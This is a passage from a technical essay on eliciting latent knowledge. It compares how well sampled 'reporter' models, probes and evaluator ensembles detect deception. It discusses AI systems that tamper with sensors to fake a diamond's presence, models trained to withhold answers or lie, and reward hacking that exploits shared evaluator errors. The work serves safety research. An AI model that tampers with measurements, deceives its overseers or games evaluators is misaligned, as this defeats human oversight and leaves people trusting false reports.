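The remaining three networks had a hidden bypass. They used a second section to read the pointer, so the number that every candidate treated as the pointer reading had no effect on the output. ISS still certified their responses to picture edits correctly. But when the auditor could also set that number directly and the cost limit was 1, 97% of runs ended in a void certificate. All the candidates made the same false prediction about what the number does, and ISS only tests predictions that the candidates disagree on.

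Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these void certificates. If the survivors are all wrong on a share $\rho$ of the allowed interventions, the number of random checks needed to catch the fault with probability $1-\beta$ is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

Here $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing the fault. For survivors that are wrong on 1% of scenes and a 5% chance of missing the fault, this comes to 300 checks, almost exactly the number that random checking required at the start, before disagreement cut it to 17. An experimenter therefore needs both disputed scenes, to choose among the available reporters with few checks, and random scenes, to test whether the right reporter is missing.

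### Who can answer when people are fooled

In the digit experiment, the auditor could get exact answers with almost no effort by running the network on an edited picture. In the vault, the question is what happened to the diamond, and the tampering fools the people who would normally answer it. The impossibility theorems concern only training scores, so they don't rule out using extra evidence, but that evidence still needs a source.

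In their original report, Christiano and colleagues recommend installing many independent sensors as a precaution but don't rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against their own system. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines several more specific ideas.

One is to hold some sensors out. The experimenter installs extra cameras, microphones or seismographs, doesn't train the predictor to forecast their readings, and shows those readings to people before they answer. Tampering that fools the main camera may then be obvious. The counterexample is a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing them. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post wrote this reporter as a formula:

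$$H_1'(A,S_1)=H_2\big(A,\,S_1,\,\hat S_2(A,S_1)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the plan, $S_1$ is the main sensor's readings, $\hat S_2$ is a prediction of the extra sensor's readings, and $H_2$ is the verdict of a person who sees everything. The reporter doesn't need the extra sensor's real readings. The AI only has to infer or guess that the sensor exists, perhaps from detecting the device or from records of what its operators did. Predicting one more sensor's readings may add little to the work of simulating a human.

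The commenter replied that operators control the training data. If all the data predate the new sensor and omit plans to install it, a system is unlikely to account for it. The reply is more plausible if the experimenter uses the extra readings only to choose among finished reporters. Training on those readings rewards a reporter for predicting them, whereas selection can keep a better-informed simulator only if the sample already contains one. But the reporters read a predictor that may represent the whole room, so a simulator of a careful investigator could predict what most instruments would show.

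Another idea is to ask about sensors that nobody built. The experimenter installs a random selection of sensors, trains a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description, and then uses the model to predict readings for many imaginary sensors. These predictions may be meaningless, because the model was trained only on descriptions of real sensors. Even an accurate prediction may be unhelpful, because an AI that tampers with every sensor it finds would have tampered with the imaginary one too, and the prediction would show the false reading.

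People could instead investigate afterwards, perhaps with an experiment designed by another AI. For example, the AI might guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows the pedestal is empty. This can fail if the tampering also affects the instruments that record the result. The experiment could also create false evidence of tampering in an untouched room. People could accept only experiments simple enough for them to understand, but those are less likely to expose a sophisticated trick.

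Trusting whichever evidence of tampering takes the fewest steps to find also doesn't help. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a 200-step tampering takes 10 steps to undo and reveal, while a 1,100-step tampering takes 100. Faking evidence of tampering from scratch would take fewer than 100 steps, so the room that has been altered most looks the safest.

Slower inquiry by experts has the same limit as extra sensors. It gives better answers wherever the evidence exists, but a reporter can imitate the expert too. In the most extreme case the centre describes, tiny machines replace every object in the room and reproduce the result of almost any test, so no amount of time or expertise would yield a reliable answer. If someone breaks an egg, for example, the machines imitate the crack and produce a yolk.

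The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are. Current systems may leave plenty of evidence that a careful inspector could find.

### One reliable answer in the vault

Suppose the experimenter puts a scale under the pedestal, and the best available source of answers is an inspector who checks both the scale and the footage. The sample contains a direct translator, a simulator of an ordinary viewer, and a simulator of the inspector. The question for each of 1,000 new scenes is whether the diamond is there. In 40 of the scenes, the camera is hacked and the pedestal is empty. In another 10, the pedestal holds a replica that weighs the same as the diamond.

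| Scenes | Number | Direct translator | Viewer simulator | Inspector simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | 950 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacked camera, empty pedestal | 40 | No | Yes | No |
| Replica of equal weight | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

The reporters disagree on 50 scenes. The experimenter checks one of the 40 scenes with the hacked camera, the scale reads zero, and the inspector correctly answers "no". This rules out the viewer simulator, which was wrong on 50 scenes. Even if the experimenter picks the worse of the two remaining reporters, that reporter is wrong on only 10.

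The translator and the inspector simulator still disagree about the replicas. If the experimenter asks the inspector again, the scale shows the expected weight, the inspector answers "yes", and the experimenter discards the translator. No disputes remain, and the surviving reporter agrees with the inspector on all 1,000 scenes. In the terms of ISS, the inspector has taken the place of the real system, so the procedure has found a reporter that matches the inspector rather than the vault.

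Testing the stone would remove the inspector simulator instead. But if the original sample had contained no translator, the first answer would have left only the inspector simulator, and no dispute would have prompted anyone to test a stone. Further random checks with the scale would never contradict the simulator. Random tests of the stone could contradict it, but the experimenter would need about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding a replica.

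## When every sampled reporter makes the same error

No method for resolving disagreements can help when all the sampled reporters give the same wrong answer. If training strongly favours the human simulator, all the sampled reporters may be simulators, and they will all answer "safe" in the scenes where the camera fools people. An experimenter who took their agreement as a sign of honesty would then trust these wrong answers more.

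Suppose 100 reporters give the same answer in a scene where a translator and a simulator would differ. If training produced the two kinds equally often, the probability of this would be about $10^{-30}$, so the experimenter can rule out an even mix. But the result doesn't change the odds between all 100 being translators and all 100 being simulators, because the reporters would agree in either case.

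Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for language models that judge other models' answers. Leaving aside constant differences between judges, write judge $j$'s score for answer $a$ as its true quality $q(a)$ plus the judge's error $e_j(a)$. For any function $h$ that averages zero,

$$q(a)+e_j(a)=\big[q(a)+h(a)\big]+\big[e_j(a)-h(a)\big]$$

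The judges give the same scores whether the true quality is $q$ or $q+h$, so their disagreement is also the same. Detecting an error that all the judges share therefore requires evidence beyond the scores or an assumption about how the judges err.

### How many runs it takes

If each training run independently has a chance $p$ of yielding a direct translator, $n$ runs include at least one with probability

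$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of runs that yield a translator | Chance with 100 runs | Chance with 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 3 million |

If each run has a small chance $p$ of producing a translator, a 95% chance of getting at least one takes about $3/p$ runs. Training a small head takes far less compute than training the predictor it reads, so thousands of runs may be practical, although each extra reporter also adds harmless disputes. Millions of runs would be much less practical, and $p$ could be so small that even those would not be enough. In the earlier example, where the translator took 200 more bits to describe than the simulator, $p$ would be below $10^{-60}$.

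*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that reasoning as a human would may be simpler than extracting the answer from the predictor, so $p$ can be low even if reporters have no goal of pleasing people.

The formula also assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful for reporters fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Suppose 1 pretrained model in 100 always produces translators when fine-tuned and the other 99 never do. Translators are still 1% of reporters overall, but 100 runs from a single pretrained model have a 1% chance of including one. Ten runs from each of 10 pretrained models have a 9.6% chance, and one run from each of 100 has the full 63% chance.

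### Showing each reporter a random part of the predictor

The competition proposal tries to raise $p$ by showing each reporter a random subset of the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a predictor in which almost every subset that permits translation also permits simulation.

How badly this damages the proposal depends on how the predictor stores the footage. Suppose translation needs 200 particular activations, simulation needs 5 others, and each reporter sees each activation with probability $s$. The share of subsets that permit only translation is

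$$s^{200}\,(1-s^5)$$

When $s$ is low, a subset usually lacks something the translator needs, and when $s$ is high, it usually contains everything the simulator needs. The share of subsets that contain everything the translator needs but not everything the simulator needs reaches its maximum of 0.9% when $s$ is about 0.995. With 500 reporters, there would be a 99% chance that at least one gets such a subset.

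Now suppose the predictor stores the footage in four separate groups of 5 activations, and any one group is enough for simulation. A predictor trained to forecast footage could easily store it in several places like this. The share becomes $s^{200}(1-s^5)^4$, which is at most about 1.5 in a million, so the experimenter would need about 2 million reporters for a 95% chance of sampling at least one from that share.

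Hiding related activations together would help if the experimenter knew which ones encoded the footage. The centre expects cleverer hiding patterns to work better but still face the same counterexample. It also describes a predictor that stores information as a list of statements, where the position of each fact depends on what the predictor detected first. A reporter restricted to a small fixed part of that list might be unable to answer most questions, and one that has access to nearly all of it can probably simulate a human.

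### Shared errors among language models

The nearest large-scale measurements of shared error come from language models built by different companies. Simple agreement rates are misleading here, because two accurate models often agree just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA:

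$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The models give the correct option average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $m$ is the number of options. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If both models give the correct option an average probability of 90% on ten-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 81.1%. If they agree 88% of the time, their score is 0.36, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement.

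Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On two sets of difficult questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of individual questions explained little of this trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching architectures may not be enough to make the mistakes varied again.

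In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) correct for accuracy by counting only the questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of the excess agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions about a diamond, because two wrong answers to such a question are always the same.

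*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, without correcting for accuracy. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so the same outcome enters both models' errors. If half the events happened, two forecasters who each picked a random number between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not by itself show that the models share mistakes, although random guessing is not the right baseline for them because real forecasts contain information.

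#### Votes and unanimous mistakes

Correlated errors reduce what an experimenter learns from each additional model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

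At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number of judges above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9.

Agreement was still useful evidence on these questions. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where it was unanimous and 36.9% of those where it split. But Kohli counted the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, so the shared errors were answers that differed from the human majority. A panel of perfect human simulators would have scored 100% on this test.

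Correlations between pairs of models also do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three reporters are each wrong on half the scenes, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the scenes, or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes this point and measures the joint failures. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%.

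For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to be right, even if only by luck. The same is true of reporters that answer yes or no. If 100 simulators make scattered errors, one of them may correctly answer "gone" after a hidden theft without any information about it.

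If the best available procedure is to choose one of the models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions on which all of them are wrong. Chen describes a simple case in which all $m$ models fail together on a share $\pi$ of questions and otherwise err independently at a rate $\alpha$:

$$\beta=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. If every reporter is a simulator and hidden thefts make up 5% of new scenes, $\beta$ stays near 5% unless a reporter contradicts the others by chance.

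#### What this implies for reporters

These measurements are only indirect evidence about reporters that all read the same predictor. Such reporters share an internal state and training labels, so they may have even more errors in common than models from different companies do. But language models can all fail a question because none of them has learned the answer. In the vault example, the predictor has the information, and a simulator fails because it doesn't use it. High agreement could also come from translators, since they all read the same facts. The language model results give reason to doubt that changing the developer or architecture makes errors independent, but they don't show how often training produces a translator.

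### Reward models that share pretraining

Reward models are a closer parallel. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's outputs, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. This training moves the outputs away from the examples that people judged, much as the vault's search can move towards plans that nobody can follow.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much shared pretraining matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for every size and task. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more on new outputs, especially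 if they came from different pretraining runs. When used to pick the best of 16 outputs, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues also used groups of five reward models to choose among candidate summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model 90% of the time when the five had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice.

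Some errors survived even when the reward models had different pretraining. When the language model trained on the average score of such a group, about half of its assistant answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another they became shorter and lost numerical details. All the reward models favoured these changes, so their disagreement could not reveal these errors, although it helped with others. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolated in the same wrong way far from the training data.

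*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with several evaluator models. A language model trained on their combined judgement became more accurate at school mathematics problems at first. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the evaluators' score kept rising, apparently because it had learned to produce answers that they all wrongly rated highly.

Searching for high scores makes shared errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that the score of the best-scoring of $K$ candidates overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ in expectation, apart from a constant for each prompt, where $v$ limits the spread of the judges' average error. Adding judges reduces the part of $v$ that comes from independent errors, but not the part that comes from shared ones. If the vault's search chose plans by asking the reporters whether the diamond was safe,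 a larger search would be more likely to find a plan for which every reporter wrongly answers yes.

### Restoring variety

The share of runs that yield a translator depends on the training method, so changing the method may help more than repeating it. Suppose one of five methods yields a translator in 10% of runs and the others never do. Running one randomly chosen method 100 times gives about a 20% chance of producing at least one translator. Running each method 20 times raises that chance to about 88%.

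Some evidence from language models supports adding variety. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites the gain from varied pretraining and also a comparison of two kinds of reward-model ensemble that need less compute. Members that each had small trained changes inside the network (a method called LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than members that shared everything but a final layer. Afrin and Shihab found that using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct answers selected on a set of mathematics problems by 2.8 percentage points.

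Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on one benchmark. The gain on mathematics problems was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. When the models differed in accuracy, majority votes among three did worse than the best of the three, by 10 points on the harder questions. Variety can therefore make a vote less accurate, but an experimenter looking for a translator needs only one good reporter, even if many of the others are bad.

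Disagreement losses add variety more directly, and on images they recovered features that ordinary retraining missed. But they weaken the simplest alarm, which is to investigate a scene whenever any reporter answers "gone". Although that alarm needs only one translator in the sample, it fails if any reporter has learned to report a theft just because the loss rewards disagreement.

Varying the predictor as well as the reporter would give the reporters less in common, but some of the new predictors might not represent the theft at all. Varying only the reporter leaves the human labels unchanged, and any reporter design that can simulate a human can fit those labels by doing so. New architectures and data would help if they made translation easier to learn relative to simulation.

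## Tests on language models

To find out how often training yields a translator, an experimenter has to know the truth in scenes that would fool people. Researchers who test language models therefore choose tasks with known answers. They add a second, misleading answer that matches the true one throughout training. A reporter that follows the misleading answer stands in for the human simulator.

### Measurement tampering

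Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the SmartVault into a set of short computer programs. Each program puts a diamond in a list called the vault, then runs several actions by a protector and a robber. It then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the diamond is gone, but a rock of equal hardness remains in the vault, and altered code makes the other two measurements indicate a diamond regardless of what the vault contains.

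The predictor is a language model trained to forecast the measurements from the program's text. The measurements always match the truth in a trusted set of 5,000 simple programs, but are sometimes wrong in a further 20,000 untrusted programs. About 10% of the untrusted programs are "fake positives", in which all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone. Another 40% are "real positives", in which the diamond is there.

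The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without truth labels for the untrusted programs. The metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here equals the chance that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one.

The stand-in for the human simulator is a classifier that predicts whether all three measurements are positive. This task is far simpler than simulating a person, who would have to interpret footage and reason about it. The predictor is also trained to forecast the measurements, so the classifier has very little left to compute.

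A second task uses stories that GPT-4 wrote about AI systems with a profit target. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive an auditor. GPT-4 also predicted what the auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. The "truth" labels are GPT-4's answers to a separate question about whether the money is really in the account, so they include any mistakes GPT-4 made in answering it.

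Probing for evidence of tampering was the most successful technique on both tasks. It uses untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other, which suggests that someone tampered with some of the measurements but not all. The experimenter trains a linear probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, then applies it to examples whose measurements are all positive. The technique requires several measurements per example and some failed tampering in the training data.

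#### ACE and DivDis

Daniels and colleagues tested both their disagreement method (ACE) and the earlier DivDis on the two tasks. They used CodeGen-350M, a small code model, for the vault task and Pythia-1B, a small general language model, for the stories. They averaged the results over eight random seeds. Both methods treated untrusted examples as unlabelled and did not use their measurements.

Probing for evidence of tampering scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 1% of that score on the vault. On the stories, ACE scored lower than probing but clearly beat the simple baselines, such as fine-tuning on the trusted set alone. DivDis also beat the baselines on both tasks but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

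Roger and colleagues had measured only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probing technique. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the predictors' random starting weights and the order of their training data, and they warn against comparing scores between the two studies. If they are right, retraining the predictor can change a score on the stories by 0.10 with the same technique.

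Two features of the benchmark helped ACE. First, about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, and Daniels and colleagues used the version of ACE that assumes a mix rate of at least 10%. In a real vault, nobody would know that rate. Second, the direction of the errors was known, because tampering makes a missing diamond look present and never the reverse. They therefore trained the heads to disagree only in that direction and kept the head that answers "gone" when they disagree. Otherwise, an experimenter would need reliable answers to choose between the heads.

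Knowing the direction does not guarantee that the chosen head is a translator. The head could answer "gone" for any program unlike the trusted ones. Daniels and colleagues point out that such disagreements are more likely because all the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones. But a head that did this would also give real positives low scores, and its AUROC would fall towards 0.5. ACE's result on the vault therefore shows that its head mostly did not do this.

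The score is less informative about whether the head detects diamonds or tampering. Some programs tamper with a measurement while the diamond stays in the vault. For these, a translator would answer "safe", but a reporter that had learned only to detect tampering would answer "gone". These programs made up half of the generated data, but Roger and colleagues left them out of the vault's validation set because either kind of detector would remove the incentive to tamper. A method can therefore score well on that set without producing a translator.

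A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when thefts are rare. Suppose the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.985, a threshold that catches 90% of fake positives also flags about 3.7% of real ones. If there were one fake positive for every four real ones, as in the vault data, 86% of the flagged positives would be fake, but if there were one for every 1,000, only about 2% would be.

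Roger and colleagues built two more tasks, on which Daniels and colleagues did not test ACE. The more realistic one is to judge whether a computer function that passes its tests is correct. On this task, no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and the simple baselines did better than the probing techniques. The predictor was poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have distinguished the wrong functions from the correct ones.

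### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, took the misleading answer from the language model's own output, rather than from measurements as in the vault programs. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, giving 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

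They then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice's name. On those prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe with perfect accuracy on them may have learned to read either one. Testing the probe on Bob's questions shows which one it learned. A probe that follows the output stands in for the human simulator.

On questions where Alice and Bob give different answers, an AUROC of 1 means a probe follows the truth and 0 means it follows Bob. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers were less predictable. If probes from different layers are about equally accurate on Alice's questions, a sample drawn from several layers could include both probes that follow the truth and probes that follow Bob.

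In the main, harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and scored them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For comparison, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between these scores, for an AUROC of about 0.79. This method uses activations from two versions of each question, one with "true" added and one with "false". The share of the gap recovered ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on sentiment.

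Probes trained without labels from Bob's prompts still recovered much of the truth, which is encouraging. But Bob is easier to tell apart from the truth than a human would be, because he follows one short rule on each task and his name shows when he will apply it. Some of the success may also need little training. Mallen and colleagues scored millions of probes with random weights, reversing any that did worse than guessing on Alice's easy questions, and found fairly many directions that separate the answers reasonably well.

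#### Models that withhold answers

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) described a harder test. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a fault they want to study. Here the fault is withholding answers that the overseer would be unlikely to find. A weaker model plays the overseer, and the researchers know the right answer to every question.

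They argue that such a model needs three properties. It should withhold only what the overseer would miss (selectivity), keep doing so when people try to get the answer out of it (robustness), and retain the knowledge needed to answer (retention). Earlier models often lacked robustness and revealed the answer after a few rounds of questioning or a short period of unrelated training. The new model revealed none of the hard answers under any prompting method in the study, although enough further training made it reveal them. Its private reasoning contained the right answer about as often as the original model's did.

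The weaker model is a more realistic substitute for a human than Bob's rules, because its mistakes come from limited ability. Two features still make the test easier than the real problem. The private reasoning states the answer in words, so anyone allowed to read it would not need a reporter. Finke and colleagues also defined difficulty by category rather than by question, so a reporter could learn which categories to distrust without learning the answers.

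### Truth probes

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the clearest example of equally accurate probes that contradict each other. In the study's game, a prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In ally trials, the secret value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

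On rival trials the two labels are always opposites. If the same probe is scored against each of them in turn, the results therefore satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1$$

A probe that looks terrible at reading the truth is equally good at reading the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and compared two probes on the same trials. Both were trained on ally trials, one with the wording under test and the other with a reference wording. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the rival trials the first had an AUROC for the truth of 0.080 and the second had 0.986. The probes read the same model at the same layer, so a difference between predictors cannot explain the gap.

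Probes trained separately on each of 14 wordings scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the single reference probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. Retraining the probe therefore produced most of the apparent change. This suggests that varying the training prompts could add useful variety to a sample of reporters, perhaps more than new random seeds would.

Training can also consistently favour the wrong kind of probe. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. Across three training runs, ally-trained probes on the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000. The model still contained the secret value, but sampling only ally-trained probes at that layer would have produced probes that all read the prescribed answer. At earlier layers, ally-trained probes read the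 truth.

The comparison with the mixed probes isn't quite fair, because they had about twice as many examples and also had truth labels for rival trials. The prompt also states the secret value, so a probe may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a version where Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, mixed probes scored no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. The models lied less consistently in that version, and the ally-trained probes did not fail as extremely as before.

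#### Probes that disagree without imitating anyone

Even probes trained to recognise correct answers can disagree for reasons unrelated to imitation. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answer was right, using three models and seven sets of questions on general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred fairly well between similar tasks, but most did much worse on others.

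The probes' weights pointed in different directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.5 for most pairs. When a penalty forced each probe to use few activations, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. Training on a mixture of the other tasks didn't solve the problem.

A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If the activations were spread evenly in every direction around the probes' thresholds, two probes at that angle would give opposite answers on a third of inputs. Real activations are not spread evenly, so this is only a rough guide to how many harmless disagreements an experimenter could create by training reporters on different subjects. These probes don't form a Rashomon set, because each was accurate on its own task and often inaccurate on the others.

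### Ensembles of probes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested large groups of probes as a way to get correct answers from a model without labels for the task itself. They hoped that if the most prominent pattern in the model's activations did not correspond to the truth, one of several others would.

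Each group combined 128 or 256 linear probes. Some groups used random directions, and others used principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. One method of combining the probes added them one at a time, first reversing any that disagreed with the group so far on at least half of the examples. The other method gave more weight to probes that did well on an easy labelled task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

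#### Distracting features

The mathematics task was to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school problem. The experimenters added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in a different tense usually changed it by less than 2.

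A probe that follows the professor is a crude human simulator, because it reports what a person in the prompt believes. The size of the drop suggests that a stated belief can interfere with probes more than superficial differences in writing do.

The political task used public statements labelled for accuracy and as left-wing or right-wing. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Only the groups of principal components matched the factual labels better. This supports the hope that the right pattern may be among several prominent ones, but the same groups did not avoid the distracting feature in a test on online comments.

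#### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Two standard unsupervised probes did much worse when trained only on correct mathematical solutions than when trained on a balanced set. When trained only on incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with the balanced set or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. An experimenter who collects vault scenes is likely to face the harmful imbalance, because most plans leave the diamond safe.

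They also mixed mathematics questions with questions of political opinion that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means that the scores for the two kinds of question look alike. Every method without truth labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Their March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describes a prompting method that ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

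Reporters could also disagree confidently about a question that has no answer, so keeping only the disputes in which both sides are confident would not remove those about ambiguous questions.

No method was reliable across the three problems, and the grouped probes helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues warn that without true answers to check against, such failures may go unnoticed until they do serious harm. But the study tests the proposal only indirectly. The experimenters did not select the probes for equal accuracy on labelled data, and they merged the probes' scores instead of examining the disagreements. They also did not test any method that fine-tunes the whole model.

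### The missing experiment

None of these studies samples many equally accurate reporters on one predictor and checks their disputed inputs against the truth. The vault programs would be a good place to start, because the truth is known, small models can forecast the measurements, and linear probes cost little to train. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train one predictor and freeze it.
2. Give every program two labels, the truth and the verdict of a stand-in for the human. Train the reporters only on programs where the two match.
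3. Train at least several hundred linear probes and small heads, and keep those whose held-out error is within a fixed tolerance of the lowest. Vary the layers, the activations each probe can read, the training examples and the wording of the prompt, not just the seed. Train some of the heads with ACE or DivDis.
4. Run the reporters on new programs and record every dispute.
5. Only then use the truth labels for the new programs to score the results.

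The experimenter should fix the tolerance, the sampling methods and any filter on the disputes before the last step. Otherwise knowledge of the truth, which nobody would have in a real vault, could influence those choices.

#### Sorting the reporters

Let $M$ be the set of new programs on which the truth $y(x)$ differs from the stand-in's verdict, and let $f(x)$ be a reporter's answer. The most important measure is how often the reporter gives the true answer on those programs:

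$$t(f)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y(x)]$$

For yes-or-no answers, $1-t(f)$ is the share of cases where $f$ agrees with the stand-in. The vault's untrusted set contains about 2,000 fake positives, enough to measure $t(f)$ to within about 2 percentage points.

A high $t(f)$ is not enough to identify a translator. The experimenter also needs to measure each reporter's accuracy on ordinary new programs and on programs that tamper with a measurement even though the diamond is safe. The table shows the pattern each kind of reporter should produce.

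| Reporter | Fake positives | Ordinary new programs | Tampering, diamond safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Right | Right | Right |
| Simulator of the stand-in | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Tampering detector | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Contrarian, which reverses the simulator on unfamiliar programs | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reader of an unrelated signal | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

If the reporters fall into clear groups near the first two rows, the proposal's central assumption holds for this predictor. They might instead form a continuous spread, because a linear probe can put some weight on the truth and some on the measurements. Disputes would then reflect different mixtures of the two, and "translator" and "simulator" would describe the trained reporters poorly.

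The share of reporters in the first row estimates how often each training method yields a translator. If 300 independent runs produce no translators, the true share is probably below 1%. A predictor's peculiarities can affect every run on it, so the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure on several predictors. The benchmark already provides eight versions of the vault data, each with a different selection of the harder actions.

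#### Scoring the disputes

If $D$ is the set of disputed programs, two figures measure how well disagreement exposes imitation:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|D\cap M|}{|D|}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|D\cap M|}{|M|}$$

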